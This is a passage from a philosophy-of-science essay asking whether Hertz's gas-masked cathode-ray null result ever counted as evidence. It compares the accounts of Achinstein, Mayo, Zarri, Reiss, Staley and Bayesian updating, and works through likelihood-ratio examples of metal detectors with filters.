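The result was subjective evidence for Hertz and for anyone who agreed with his interpretation. It was not subjective evidence for Thomson in 1897.

It is harder to say whether Hertz's null result was epistemic-situation evidence, because that depends on how much of his knowledge we count. He knew that the gas conducted, which might have led a very careful physicist to ask whether the field was reaching the rays. Hertz asked a similar question and tried to deal with it, so it seems fair to call him justified, though less clearly than most retellings suggest. If he was, the result is still epistemic-situation evidence today, relative to what he knew in 1883.

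The result was never veridical evidence, because cathode rays are charged. Whether it was potential evidence is harder to decide, and the answer matters more to anyone who has just discovered that their instrument hid an effect.

### Why Achinstein says it never was evidence

Achinstein (2000), in *Why Philosophical Theories of Evidence Are (and Ought To Be) Ignored*, gives two reasons why scientists ignore philosophers' theories of evidence. He thinks the usual theories set too weak a standard for evidence, since scientists want a good reason to believe a hypothesis. He also thinks these theories treat the link between evidence and hypothesis as a matter of logic or calculation, whereas scientists usually have to investigate it. Both points are premises in his argument about Hertz.

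Achinstein supports his demand that evidence provide a good reason for belief with a case that Zarri describes in *Should Scientists Ignore Philosophical Theories of Evidence?* Someone sees a black raven and offers it as evidence that all ravens are black. One bird is a small sample. Worse, if the observer deliberately took it from a cage marked "black birds", he would have found a black bird whatever colour other ravens are, so his observation is no reason to believe anything about them. Hertz's gas similarly guaranteed a null result.

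The claim that scientists have to investigate the link rests on cases where a result is correct but turns out to be worthless for its purpose. *Empirical Evidence Claims Are A Priori* (Rowbottom, 2011) discusses one of Achinstein's cases, a masked null result from a 1995 paper. A study of 1,000 patients who took a pill seems to show that Mary will not become pregnant while she takes it. Then someone learns that all 1,000 were infertile before they started. Nobody has found a mistake in the count of pregnancies, but the study no longer gives Mary any reason to rely on the pill.

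In a real example from archaeology, researchers in China found burned animal bones in the same layer as stone tools and what looked like wood ash. Many took this as evidence that people were making campfires there between 200,000 and 500,000 years ago. As Zarri recounts, later analysis showed that the "ash" was minerals and clay. The bones really were burned, but on their own they were not very good evidence that humans had lit the fire, and no one could have discovered this by applying logic to the original reports.

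Achinstein accepts that there are exceptions. If a room contains 50 people, one can calculate, without further investigation, a probability of about 97 percent that at least two of them share a birthday. Reiss (2014), in *What's Wrong With Our Theories of Evidence?*, agrees that one normally has to investigate, but thinks Achinstein's theory neglects the reasoner's situation. Cassini (2006), in *Sobre el carácter no empírico de los enunciados de confirmación*, argues instead that all claims about what confirms what are a priori, meaning that one can establish them without observation.

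If both premises are right, a later discovery can show that a result never was evidence. The gas was there from the start, so if it means that the motionless shadow is not a good reason to think the rays are uncharged, the shadow never was a good reason. Leplin, in his review of *Philosophy of Science Matters*, says that on this theory Hertz simply had bad luck, like someone whose justified belief falls short of knowledge.

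Zarri thinks the examples do not prove this much. They show that the result is not evidence now, but it might have been evidence until Thomson's work. He points out that someone growing up does not falsify the old claim that she was a child.

The comparison is weak, because a child changes as she grows up and Hertz's result did not change. For Zarri's view to work, being evidence would have to be more like being famous, which a person can stop being without changing. He accepts something close to this, since he holds that a result is always evidence for a community with shared standards of inquiry. Achinstein had already replied to a similar proposal that made evidence relative to a person or a situation. He said that scientists want to know whether Hertz's results are evidence that the rays are neutral, not only whether they were evidence for someone in Hertz's position. He added that it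 is often hard to learn enough about a person's situation to answer the narrower question. Zarri's answer to this last point is reasonable, since what a whole community knows is mostly public. But his proposal still changes the question, because a physicist in 1897 deciding whether to believe that the rays were uncharged would not have been helped by hearing that the German physicists of 1883 had followed their own standards.

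### Misleading spots and flawed tests

Hertz never had veridical evidence that cathode rays are uncharged, because they are charged. The gas is irrelevant to this verdict, which would be the same if he had run a perfect test that came out null by a freak accident. Potential evidence can support a false hypothesis, so a mask can make a difference only by preventing the result from being potential evidence.

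Sam's spots did support a false hypothesis, and some statisticians call such evidence misleading. Bandyopadhyay, Brittan and Taper (2016), in *Veridical and Misleading Evidence*, quote Richard Royall on a medical test that is positive for 94 percent of people with a disease and 2 percent of people without it. Royall says that if a healthy woman tests positive, her doctor makes no error in calling the result strong evidence of disease, because the evidence itself is misleading.

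Hertz's result could have been misleading in the same way, or it could have been no evidence at all. It would be no evidence if it had what Achinstein calls an evidential flaw. Huang explains the difference with two murder investigations. In one, detectives find a suspect's DNA on duct tape, but it got there by accidental transfer. Huang regards this procedure as flawed, so the tape is not evidence that the suspect is the killer. In the other, a surveillance camera records a killer with the face of a man, M, and the police later discover that M's identical twin did it. Huang still treats the footage as potential evidence against M, because the camera worked and few people have an identical twin.

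The study of infertile patients suggests that Achinstein would treat a masked null result like the duct tape. Nobody in that study could have become pregnant, just as no cathode ray in Hertz's tube could have moved the middle of the shadow. Achinstein said that learning about the infertility "should make us withdraw, or at least modify" what we had claimed for the study.

It is less clear why the footage of the twin should be any better than Hertz's result. The camera could not distinguish M from his brother, just as Hertz's tube could not distinguish charged rays from uncharged ones. Under Huang's definition, a procedure is flawed if its result is not informative enough to be a good reason for the hypothesis. This does not settle the matter, because we would have to know whether the result is a good reason before we could apply the definition.

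The answer depends on how the test is described. Suppose 200 laboratories run deflection tests, 100 on uncharged rays and 100 on charged rays. The tubes vary in quality, and only 90 of the laboratories with charged rays see a deflection. Of the 110 laboratories that report a null result, 100 have uncharged rays. If we know only that a deflection test came out null, the probability that the rays are uncharged is therefore about 91 percent.

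Now suppose that all 200 tubes contain as much gas as Hertz's did. Every laboratory reports a null result, and the rays are uncharged in exactly half of the tubes. Given a null result, the probability that the rays are uncharged is therefore one half. The first condition requires a probability above one half, so the result fails it.

Hertz's null result may well have been potential evidence, like Sam's spots, if we describe his experiment as "a deflection test", but not if we describe it as "a deflection test in this gas". Both descriptions are accurate, so Achinstein's requirement that the background be true does not help us choose between them. The numbers are invented, and a third description might give another answer. Perhaps most of the tubes that anyone could make in 1883 contained too much gas, in which case even "a deflection test with the pumps of the day" would count as flawed.

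Trying to settle this by including every relevant fact, whether or not anyone knew it, would leave little point in distinguishing potential from veridical evidence, because nothing false could then have potential evidence in its favour. Huang leans towards this approach when he explains a good reason as one that would be strong enough from the point of view of an omniscient God. But an omniscient God would also know about Sam's virus, and so would not regard his spots as a reason to suspect measles.

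A better approach is to include facts about the test and leave out facts about the thing being tested. The gas was part of Hertz's apparatus, whereas the virus was part of Sam's illness. This gives the verdict Achinstein wants in both cases. It also matches how experimenters usually think, since they blame themselves for a bad tube but attribute a rare disease to bad luck. However, the two kinds of fact are not completely separate. The gas in Hertz's tube conducted because the rays were passing through it, so the rays he was studying helped to hide the effect.

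Someone deciding today whether to rely on the 1883 result should use the description that mentions the gas, because the gas is a known reason for the shadow to stay still. The description without the gas serves other purposes, such as judging whether Hertz had chosen a sensible kind of experiment. Achinstein wanted an answer that would not vary with the asker's purpose. His definition provides one only after somebody has decided what belongs in *B*, and in a case like this that decision determines whether the result counts as evidence.

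### A blind instrument and an effect that really is absent

In all these cases the instrument hid something that was there, but an instrument can also be unable to detect an effect that happens to be absent. Suppose a driver's fuel gauge has jammed on empty and her tank happens to be empty too. Her belief that the tank is empty is true, so whether the reading is veridical evidence depends on whether the empty tank explains it. It seems not to, because the jam is enough to explain the needle's position, which would have been the same if the tank had been full.

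Other blind instruments are less straightforward. Suppose the metal detector whose filter ignores iron is used in a field with no cannonball. The detector stays silent, but the filter has had nothing to remove. Similarly, if nobody tries to break into a house with an excellent lock, the natural explanation for why nothing was stolen is that no burglar came, even though the lock would have kept one out. So one could say that the detector was silent because there was no ball.

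Suppose the cathode rays in Hertz's tube had been uncharged but had still made the gas conduct. There would then have been little or no field in the middle of the tube. Giving the rays a charge would not by itself have moved the shadow, and neither would removing the gas. The rays' lack of charge and the weakness or absence of the field would each have been enough to keep the shadow still, and there is no obvious reason to pick one of them as the explanation.

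Achinstein's theory does not settle these cases. He treats an explanation as a statement such as "the reason the shadow stayed still is that the rays were uncharged", and he counts the explanation as correct if the statement is true. Huang notes that Achinstein gives no conditions for when such a statement is true. Newman likewise complains that Achinstein leaves explanatory connection almost undefined.

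If this gap is filled in the wrong way, useless instruments become sources of evidence. Suppose the probability that the rays are uncharged is 70 percent before a blind test, and therefore still 70 percent after it. If a lack of charge counts as the explanation of a null result whenever the rays are uncharged, then the probability of an explanatory connection is also 70 percent, and the null result meets every condition for potential evidence. If the rays are in fact uncharged, it is also veridical evidence. But a physicist could get the same null result by leaving the battery disconnected, and that result cannot be evidence about cathode rays.

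One way to avoid this is to say that the absence of an effect explains a null result only if the test would have come out differently had the effect been present. Then the null results from the jammed gauge, the filtered detector and the gas-filled tube are not evidence of absence. This differs a little from how people talk about burglars and locks, but the difference seems justified. It also matters little for tests that usually work. If 10 of the 100 laboratories with uncharged rays had blind tubes, their null results no longer have the right explanation. The probability of an explanatory connection, given a null result in "a deflection test", then falls from 91 percent to about 82 percent (90 in 110).

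Douven suggests a simpler definition with the same benefit: *E* is evidence for *H* if *H* is probable given *E* and more probable given *E* than without it. A completely blind test never changes the probability of the hypothesis, so under this definition it can never provide evidence, and nobody has to make a judgment about explanation. Kronz (1992), in *Carnap and Achinstein on evidence*, also defended the second condition, arguing that raising a hypothesis's probability comes closer to what scientists mean by evidence than Achinstein's potential evidence does.

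Achinstein has a possible counterexample. You believe a patient is taking a medicine that has a 95 percent chance of relieving his symptoms. You then learn that he is actually taking a different one, which has a 90 percent chance. Achinstein thinks this information is evidence that the patient will get relief, even though it makes relief slightly less probable. Douven is not persuaded. He says one could compare the new probability with the one you held before you got the wrong information about the medicine, or call the new information a good reason to expect relief without calling it evidence. Whichever of them is right about the patient, Douven's definition handles blind instruments better, because Achinstein's needs an extra rule about explanation to reject them.

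### A standard that scientists cannot check

To find out whether his result was veridical evidence, Hertz would have had to know whether cathode rays were charged, which was the question he had built the experiment to answer. Gerald Doppelt objects that a concept of evidence is not relevant to scientists if they cannot tell when it applies. Philip Kitcher similarly complains that Achinstein's definition does not help scientists with their aim of making their judgements accord with the evidence. As Newman reports it, Kitcher compares the definition to telling people to believe the truth without telling them how to recognise it.

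Achinstein answers that he is defining evidence, and that how to recognise it is a separate question. He compares evidence to a symptom, since spots can be a sign of measles even if nobody realises it. Such a definition can be correct but of little practical use. Defining an edible mushroom as one that people can eat safely does not help someone tell whether an unfamiliar mushroom is edible.

This is a good reply to the charge that the definition is wrong, but a weaker one to the charge that scientists have no use for it. Achinstein invited the second charge. According to Huang, he took on a challenge from a dean of science who wanted a theory of evidence to help settle scientists' disputes, such as whether their data are enough to say that a hypothesis is true. Leplin thinks this ambition explains why so many critics have misunderstood Achinstein, since they expected a theory meant to be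 useful to scientists to tell scientists what to do.

Newman doubts that Achinstein has shown veridical evidence to be the most important kind. He compares the disagreement to an old one about justified belief, in which externalists think a person's belief can be justified by facts she is unaware of, while internalists think she has to be able to give her reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* tests the externalist view with a man who reliably tells male chicks from female ones but has no idea that he gets them right. People disagree about whether he is justified in believing that a particular chick is female. Newman thinks intuitions about evidence are divided in much the same way, and that Achinstein was too quick to settle on one side.

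The critics ask a more searching question, which Leplin attributes to Kitcher, Doppelt, Helen Longino and Kent Staley. If scientists justifiably believe that a result is evidence, and their hypothesis is also true, what else could they need? The driver with a jammed gauge and an empty tank was justified in trusting the gauge and right that the tank was empty, but she still lacked a gauge that responded to the petrol. If she fills the tank, it will still read empty. A scientist in her position would have reached a true conclusion, but her instrument would mislead her the next time she used it.

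Scientists can often test the connection between the instrument and the effect before they know whether the hypothesis is true. Thomson, for example, could measure how well the gas conducted without first knowing whether the rays had a charge. Mayo (2000) makes the reliability of such connections central to her account. Kitcher and Doppelt are right that Hertz could not have checked whether his result was veridical evidence. But he could have checked whether an electric field was reaching the rays, and he had a reason to do so even if he was already justified in trusting his result.

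## What other accounts of evidence say about the result

### Whether the test could have come out otherwise

Deborah Mayo builds her account of evidence on the question Hertz left open, whether his test could have given a different result. In *Experimental Practice and an Error Statistical Account of Evidence*, Mayo (2000) says that a result is good evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a severe test. The result must fit the hypothesis, and the procedure must have had a very low probability of producing so good a fit if the hypothesis were false.

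In a test with only two outcomes, the severity of a null result equals the test's sensitivity. If a smoke alarm sounds in 95 of 100 kitchen fires and is now silent, the claim that nothing is burning passes with a severity of 95 percent. If the instrument hides the effect completely, both sensitivity and severity are zero.

The condition about fit matters too. An alarm might sound on 95 days in 100 whether or not there is a fire. Silence is rare during fires, so a silent day satisfies the condition about false hypotheses. But silence is equally rare on other days, so the owner learns nothing from it. Mayo leaves open what counts as a suitable notion of fit, but to exclude this alarm, that notion has to require that silence be more probable without a fire than with one.

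Mayo applies her conditions to Hertz's null result, which fits the hypothesis that cathode rays are neutral. But the gas made the same result likely even if the rays were charged, so it was not evidence of neutrality, even in 1883. Mayo describes the result as an electrometer needle that stayed at rest, although the gas explanation applies to the deflection test. The electrometer test looks stronger on her condition about false hypotheses, because the charged rod swung the needle too far to measure. It is weaker on fit, because the needle did register some charge, which fits neutral rays only if one accepts Hertz's reasons for setting it aside.

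Mayo thinks her verdict about 1883 distinguishes her from Bayesians, who count a result as evidence if it should raise the probability a person gives to a hypothesis. She grants that a Bayesian can use the news about the gas to revise Hertz's probabilities, but argues that this is different from showing that his data were not evidence at the time.

The best Bayesian answer is that a probability can be relative to a set of facts, even if nobody knew them. Relative to facts that include the gas, Hertz's result had no bearing on the charge of the rays, even in 1883.

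The Bayesian still needs a reason to prefer the background that includes the gas to the one Hertz had in mind. Mayo needs a similar reason, because severity depends on what counts as the test procedure. In the 200 imaginary laboratories described earlier, 10 of the 100 with charged rays saw no deflection, so a null result has a severity of 90 percent if the procedure is "a deflection test". The severity drops to zero if the procedure is "a deflection test in gas like Hertz's". Mayo could sensibly say that the procedure is the one Hertz actually ran, gas included, but a Bayesian could give the same answer.

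Mayo also thinks, unlike Bayesians, that outcomes a test could have produced but did not should affect how one reads its actual outcome. For example, Weber's critics suspected that he had chosen what would count as a signal after looking at his data, which would have made a false positive more likely. The disagreement between Mayo and Bayesians hardly affects a simple null result, because both use the same probability of a null result when the effect is present.

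Reiss objects that Mayo's standard is too strict for ordinary science. If a study finds that people exposed to aflatoxin, a mould toxin, get more liver cancer, but does not control for other causes, the test was not severe. Reiss says that Mayo would then have to deny that the correlation is evidence at all. A null result from an instrument that partly hid the effect raises the same difficulty. Mayo leaves room for weak evidence by saying that data are good evidence "to the extent that" a test was severe, but she gives little guidance on how to use such evidence.

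### Evidence relative to stated assumptions

Rowbottom, who discussed the study of infertile patients, thinks a discovery like Thomson's does not change the relation between evidence and hypothesis. On this view, given the result and the background, we can work out whether the result supports the hypothesis without further observation. We need observation only to find out whether the result and the background are true.

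In the pill study, none of the 1,000 patients became pregnant. Rowbottom suggests that this report alone might leave the probability that Mary will not become pregnant at one half. If scientists add the assumption that the study was not flawed, the probability rises to one. They can make this assumption as a working hypothesis and drop it when they learn that the patients were infertile.

Hertz's evidence would then have two parts, the motionless shadow and the assumption that the test was sound. Together they will always support neutrality. But the test was not sound, so Hertz never had the evidence he thought he had.

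The assumption that "the test was not flawed" is too broad if it means that the test gave the right answer, because it then turns any null result into proof of absence, even one obtained by tossing a coin. Hertz needed a narrower assumption, such as that the field at the rays was about as strong as he had calculated from the battery and the gap between the strips. Someone would then have to check that assumption in the laboratory, which is the kind of investigation Achinstein says scientists have to do. Rowbottom himself argues that the two accounts fit scientific practice equally well. It is hard to think of an experiment that followers of only one account would run.

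### Evidence that can lapse

Zarri's view that Hertz had evidence and lost it rests on what he calls a context of inquiry, a community's agreed standards for observing, reasoning and settling disputes. A result that meets these standards counts as evidence until further evidence defeats it. He thinks some standards are ruled out because they would be so counterproductive that no community could adopt them.

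Zarri can therefore agree in part with both Rowbottom and Achinstein. A physicist who knows her community's standards can know without an experiment that a motionless shadow is evidence of neutrality unless something defeats it, but she has to investigate to learn whether something has.

Zarri's main difficulty is saying what defeats a result. If the gas defeated it, the result was defective from the start and was never evidence. He therefore has to say that the result is defeated when somebody finds out about the gas, but then he must also say who has to find out and how sure they have to be. Thomson suspected the gas before he had measured how well it conducted, and some supporters of the ether theory had their own explanation for the deflections. A community could also keep its evidence indefinitely by never checking its instruments, unless its standards required it to check.

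Hertz's result may not have met the standards of 1883 either. If those standards required physicists to follow up a known threat to a result, such as Hittorf's discovery about the gas, Hertz's result was not evidence even for physicists at the time.

### Support without a good reason to believe

Part of the disagreement may come from using the word "evidence" for two things. Reiss says that a fact supports a hypothesis if it is a sign that the hypothesis is true, and that a hypothesis has warrant if the facts together give a good reason to infer it. Suppose a test detects every case of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, but is also positive for 5 percent of healthy people. A positive result raises a patient's probability of having the disease from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent, which supports the diagnosis but is far from enough to warrant it.

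Reiss thinks evidence can still support a hypothesis even when it has a good alternative explanation. He imagines a suspect whose fingerprints are on a murder weapon but who has an innocent explanation for them and an unshakeable alibi. The fingerprints still support his guilt, although nobody has any reason to infer that he is guilty. Reiss does not discuss Hertz, but if the motionless shadow is like the fingerprints, it still supports neutrality today, and Thomson removed only the warrant for inferring it.

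The comparison is imperfect because the suspect's fingerprints may still be more likely to appear on the weapon if he is the murderer than if he is not, whereas a motionless shadow in Hertz's gas is equally likely with neutral or charged rays. If the shadow still counts as support, that kind of support doesn't help anyone decide what to believe about the rays.

Reiss could instead say that the support has gone too, because he thinks what counts as evidence depends both on how the world works and on what people know about it. He says fingerprints would not be evidence of who committed a murder if nobody had developed a way to identify people from them. This conflicts with Achinstein's idea of potential evidence, which does not depend on what anyone knows. Reiss complains that existing theories do not explain how a change in background knowledge changes a fact's status as evidence, but he does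 not explain this either.

He also argues that the standard depends on the purpose of an inquiry and the consequences of a mistake. An illegally taped telephone call may convince a detective but be inadmissible in court. Similarly, the team that swept a field for a cannonball might accept a slightly doubtful null result if a museum wanted the ball for its collection. They should demand much stronger evidence if they were looking for an unexploded shell under a future playground.

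Another of Reiss's examples shows why information about an instrument can matter. Some researchers report that one thing causes another, but you know they are careless with spreadsheets. Then you hear that two teams of students now check all their calculations independently. This gives you a good reason to believe the reported effect. But the checking does not explain the effect, the effect does not explain the checking, and nothing else explains both, so Achinstein's definition excludes the checking as evidence. Someone who discovers a mask also learns something about the instrument, but it should make her less confident about the world.

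### How secure the claim is

The philosopher Kent Staley holds that a claim about evidence becomes more secure as scientists exclude more possible errors. They can exclude an error by checking for it, or by weakening the conclusion until it would hold despite the error. Hertz tried the first, without success, when he moved his plates inside the glass. He could safely have claimed only that the rays did not bend visibly in that tube with that battery, but physicists would have learned little from this about what the rays were.

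On Staley's approach, Hertz's claim to have evidence was insecure in 1883, even if he was justified in making it. Once physicists knew about the gas, the claim was no longer merely insecure, because the error had actually occurred. One has to define evidence before asking how secure a claim to have it is, so Staley's approach can be combined with Mayo's or Achinstein's.

This account also has a limit when an instrument hides an effect, because scientists can deliberately rule out only the errors they have thought of. A claim may look secure simply because nobody has imagined the fault.

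Leplin complains that critics such as Staley wanted advice from a theory that only defines evidence. Security does provide guidance, though a claim can be thoroughly checked and still be false. That drawback seems acceptable in a standard that scientists can act on.

### Undercutting and Bayesian updating

The Bayesian reply to Mayo assumed that learning of a mask would remove the support a null result had given. Jonathan Weisberg has argued that a standard Bayesian rule can prevent this loss of support.

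The simplest rule is conditionalization. When someone becomes certain of a fact, her new probability for any claim should be her old probability for that claim given the fact. Richard Jeffrey extended the rule to experiences that leave people less than certain. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg’s Paradox is a False Alarm*, gives the example of Sophia, who looks at a sock and raises her probability that it is red from 10 to 90 percent. Jeffrey's rule takes these new probabilities as given and adjusts her probability for every other claim *A* to match:

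P_new(*A*) = P_old(*A* | red) × P_new(red) + P_old(*A* | not red) × P_new(not red)

The rule changes the probabilities of "red" and "not red", but not the probability of *A* given each of them. Philosophers call this property rigidity.

Let *A* be the claim that the lighting makes every sock look red. Before Sophia looks, she thinks the lighting is irrelevant to the sock's real colour, so P_old(*A* | red) and P_old(*A* | not red) both equal P_old(*A*). Putting this into the equation gives P_new(*A*) = P_old(*A*). By rigidity, P_new(*A* | red) also equals P_old(*A*), so the lighting and the colour are still independent. If she then learns that *A* is true, her probability that the sock is red stays at 90 percent, when it should have gone back to 10 percent.

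A null result can cause the same problem. Suppose a team is about to sweep a field that, for all it knows, is equally likely to be any of 80, half of which contain a cannonball. The detector's iron filter is on in a quarter of the fields with a ball and a quarter of those without. The detector always sounds over a ball when the filter is off, and never sounds otherwise. The team sweeps the field and hears nothing.

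| Number of fields out of 80 | No ball, filter on | No ball, filter off | Ball, filter on | Ball, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sweep | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| After applying Jeffrey's rule to "ball" and "no ball" | 16 | 48 | 4 | 12 |
| After conditionalizing on silence | 16 | 48 | 16 | 0 |

The detector would be silent in 50 of the original fields, and 40 of those contain no ball, so the probability of no ball should rise from 50 to 80 percent. Both of the lower rows give this answer. (The bottom row scales the 50 silent fields up to 80 to make the rows comparable.)

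The team then finds a log showing that the filter was on. In the bottom row, this leaves 16 fields without a ball and 16 with one, so the probability of no ball returns to 50 percent. In the middle row, it leaves 16 without a ball and four with one, so the probability stays at 80 percent even though the sweep was useless. The middle row is wrong because it includes 12 fields with a ball where the filter was off and the detector would have sounded. It also keeps the probability that the filter was on at 25 percent, when silence should have raised it to 40 percent because the filter makes silence more likely.

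Huber argues that Jeffrey's rule is not at fault. If Sophia updates only on "red" and "not red", the calculation contains no information about why she became more confident. For all she knows, she heard about the sock from a friend or had a lapse of rationality. News about the lighting then gives her no reason to change her mind. Wagner's *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* (2011) likewise argues that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong set of possibilities. If the team applies Jeffrey's rule to all four columns of the table and starts from the probabilities in the bottom row, the log has the right effect.

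Conditionalizing on the detector's silence may not solve every case. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, points out that the problem can return if someone later has reason to doubt what she updated on. For instance, the team might learn that the man wearing the headphones had taken out his hearing aid, so the detector may not have been silent.

Miller answers that updating rules cover only part of how people learn from experience. An experience first changes some probabilities directly, and people then use the rule to work out the consequences. The direct changes can affect several claims at once, including how they bear on one another, so they can make the filter relevant to the ball even though the two started out independent. This makes undercutting possible, but somebody has to judge how the filter matters before applying the rule. Miller accepts that the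 Bayesian rules do not determine the direct changes.

Others have proposed new rules. Konek, in *The Art of Learning*, agrees with Weisberg that Jeffrey's rule mishandles later undercutting, and defends a replacement on grounds of accuracy. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, thinks the existing rules do not cover evidence whose meaning depends on a theory. As Huber describes it, Gallow's first rule would let the team learn something conditional: if the filter was off, there is no ball, and if it was on, they have learned nothing.

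In the 80 fields, this rule gives a probability of 87.5 percent that there is no ball. When the team finds the log, that probability correctly falls to 50 percent. But until then, the rule keeps the probability that the filter was on at 25 percent, so it overstates how strongly silence supports there being no ball. Gallow's more general rule adds a number for how strongly the evidence supports each theory. Silence is twice as likely with the filter on as with it off, and weighting the two theories in that ratio brings the probability of no ball back to 80 percent. Huber argues that both of Gallow's rules are just Jeffrey's rule applied to a finer set of possibilities.

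For most null results, Huber's and Wagner's replies seem sufficient, because experimenters can record what the instrument showed and update on that. The danger is greater when they pass on only their conclusion. If a note tells a builder that the field is 80 percent likely to be clear but doesn't mention a detector, he won't know that later news about a faulty filter affects that probability. The team should send him the reading and the settings along with the probability.

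### Where the verdicts differ

The table compares the accounts' verdicts on Hertz's deflection test. The entry for Reiss is an inference from his other examples.

| Account | Was the result evidence of neutrality in 1883? | Is it evidence once physicists know about the gas? |
|---|---|---|
| Achinstein (potential evidence) | No, if the background includes the gas | No |
| Mayo | No, because the test was not severe | No |
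| Bayesian | Yes, relative to a background that omits the gas; no, relative to one that includes it | The same two answers, but physicists should now use the second |
| Rowbottom | Only together with the false assumption that the test was sound | The relation is unchanged, but physicists drop the assumption |
| Zarri | Yes, if it met the community's standards | No |
| Reiss | It gave support, and perhaps warrant | It gives no warrant, though it may still give support |
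| Staley | The claim that it was evidence was insecure | The claim is false |

Much of the disagreement about Hertz's 1883 result is over what "evidence" means. Mayo and Zarri give opposite answers, but they could agree about everything that happened in his laboratory and about whether he was careless. Both would advise a physicist who knows about the gas not to rely on Hertz's result. The dispute between Achinstein and Rowbottom over whether claims about evidence are a priori makes as little difference to that physicist.

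The accounts can differ on what a team may claim before anyone has found a fault. Suppose the team hears nothing in the field and has not checked whether the detector could find a ball. On Mayo's account, they should not yet claim evidence that the field is empty. On Zarri's, they may claim it if their community accepts unchecked sweeps, and keep claiming it until something defeats it. If the community requires a positive control, they should not yet claim it on either account.

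The choice of account also matters when the mask is only partial. Suppose half of 100 fields contain a ball and a partly masked detector finds only 30 percent of the balls. It is silent in the 50 empty fields and in 35 of the others, so silence raises the probability that a field is empty from 50 to about 59 percent. A Bayesian counts this as weak evidence of absence. Achinstein's definition requires a probability above one half that the absence of a ball explains the silence. If we add the rule that absence explains silence only where a ball would have made the detector sound, it does so in only 15 of the 85 silent fields, or about 18 percent, so the silence is not evidence. A team that used only what Achinstein calls evidence would discard the null result, while a Bayesian team would begin its next sweep with a 59 percent probability that each silent field is empty.

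## Calculating what the masked result still supports

The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. Suppose an expedition digs for the fossil of a form halfway between two species. Finding one would support the idea that the species share an ancestor, because a find is more probable if they do than if they don't. On either hypothesis, the probabilities of finding a fossil and of finding none add up to 1, so finding none must be more probable if the species have no common ancestor. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the risk principle, since any experiment that could confirm a hypothesis could also count against it. Sober therefore reads the slogan as a loose way of saying that absence of evidence is often very weak evidence of absence.

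This argument fails at its first step if the mask is total. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) imagines a cabin in the snow. Bear tracks are more likely if a bear has visited, so unmarked snow is normally evidence that none has. But if you are staying with a friend who covers up any bear tracks he finds, you will see unmarked snow whether or not a bear came, so it is not evidence that none did.

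Strevens thinks the statisticians may mean something stronger than Sober allows. Everyone can agree that an unsuccessful dig counts against the intermediate form. How much it counts depends on how likely the expedition was to miss the fossil if the form existed, which depends on where the animals lived, what preyed on them, how often their remains fossilized and where the expedition dug. Scientists will disagree about all of these. A successful dig avoids this problem, because the fossil could not exist unless the form had. Strevens suggests that the slogan is about objective evidence, whose strength scientists can agree on. Without that agreement, he says, they cannot tell whether the form never existed or they have not looked hard enough. He admits that this is a rather extreme doctrine, since it implies that no unsuccessful search is scientific evidence of absence unless the searchers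 have looked everywhere.

People who use instruments usually have an advantage over fossil hunters because they can measure how often the instrument misses. A team can bury a cannonball and count how often a metal detector sounds over it. No one can test a fossil expedition this way, because that would require burying extinct animals. Strevens's worry applies again if the team learns of a mask but cannot say how strong it was, or whether it was operating at all.

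### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a null result supports absence:

likelihood ratio = P(null result | effect absent) / P(null result | effect present)

To apply it, one converts the probability of absence into odds and multiplies:

odds of absence afterwards = odds of absence beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose half of the fields the team might sweep contain a cannonball, so the odds that a given field has none are 1 to 1. With its iron filter off, the detector sounds in 90 of every 100 fields with a ball, a sensitivity of 0.9. It also sounds in five of every 100 fields without a ball, because it picks up old nails. The probability of silence is therefore 0.95 in a field without a ball and 0.10 in a field with one. The ratio of these probabilities is 9.5, so silence raises the odds that a field has no ball to 9.5 to 1, which is a probability of 9.5/10.5,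 or about 90 percent.

The table compares this with four kinds of mask.

| Condition of the detector | P(silence), no ball | P(silence), ball | Likelihood ratio | Probability of no ball after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 90% |
| Filter on, a total mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Weak filter, a partial mask | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 58% |
| 60 percent chance that the filter was on | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.53 | 60% |
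| Safety cut-out that only a ball triggers | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 49% |

With the filter fully on, the detector picks up neither nails nor cannonballs, so it is silent in every field. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a team that learns the filter was on should lower its confidence in absence from 90 percent back to 50 percent.

The probability of a ball has then risen from 10 to 50 percent only because the team has cancelled an earlier change that it should not have made, although the rise can feel like evidence of a ball. The team returns to its starting probability, which need not be 50 percent. If an old map had persuaded the team that the field had only a 20 percent chance of being empty, silence would have raised this to about 70 percent, and news of the filter would bring it back to 20.

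A weak filter might cut the sensitivity to 0.3 while still letting through signals from nails near the surface. Repeated sweeps can make up for this if each has an independent 30 percent chance of finding the ball. Seven silent sweeps then support absence slightly better than one sweep with the filter off. If the detector misses the ball because the ball is too deep, it will probably miss it every time, and the extra sweeps add much less evidence. Under a total mask they add none, because each silent sweep multiplies the odds by 1.

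### When nobody knows whether the mask was operating

Often the team knows that the filter hides cannonballs but has lost the record of its settings. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the filter was on, whether or not the field contains a ball. It can average over the two possibilities, weighting each by its probability, as Strevens does for the ways an expedition might miss a fossil:

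P(silence | ball) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.64

P(silence | no ball) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98

The detector is 1.53 times as likely to be silent in an empty field as in a field with a ball. In 200 fields, half of them with a ball, it would be silent in 98 empty fields and 64 fields with a ball, so a silent field has about a 60 percent probability of being empty. The filter would be on in 120 of those 162 silent fields, so silence also raises the probability that the filter was on, from 60 to about 74 percent. Keeping track of both changes prevents Weisberg's problem.

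Finding the log would settle whether the filter was on. Repeating the sweep with the same unknown setting would help much less. Even if each pass had an independent 90 percent chance of finding the ball with the filter off, no number of silent passes could raise the probability that the field is empty above about 62 percent. Each pass would mostly make the filter a more likely explanation for the silence.

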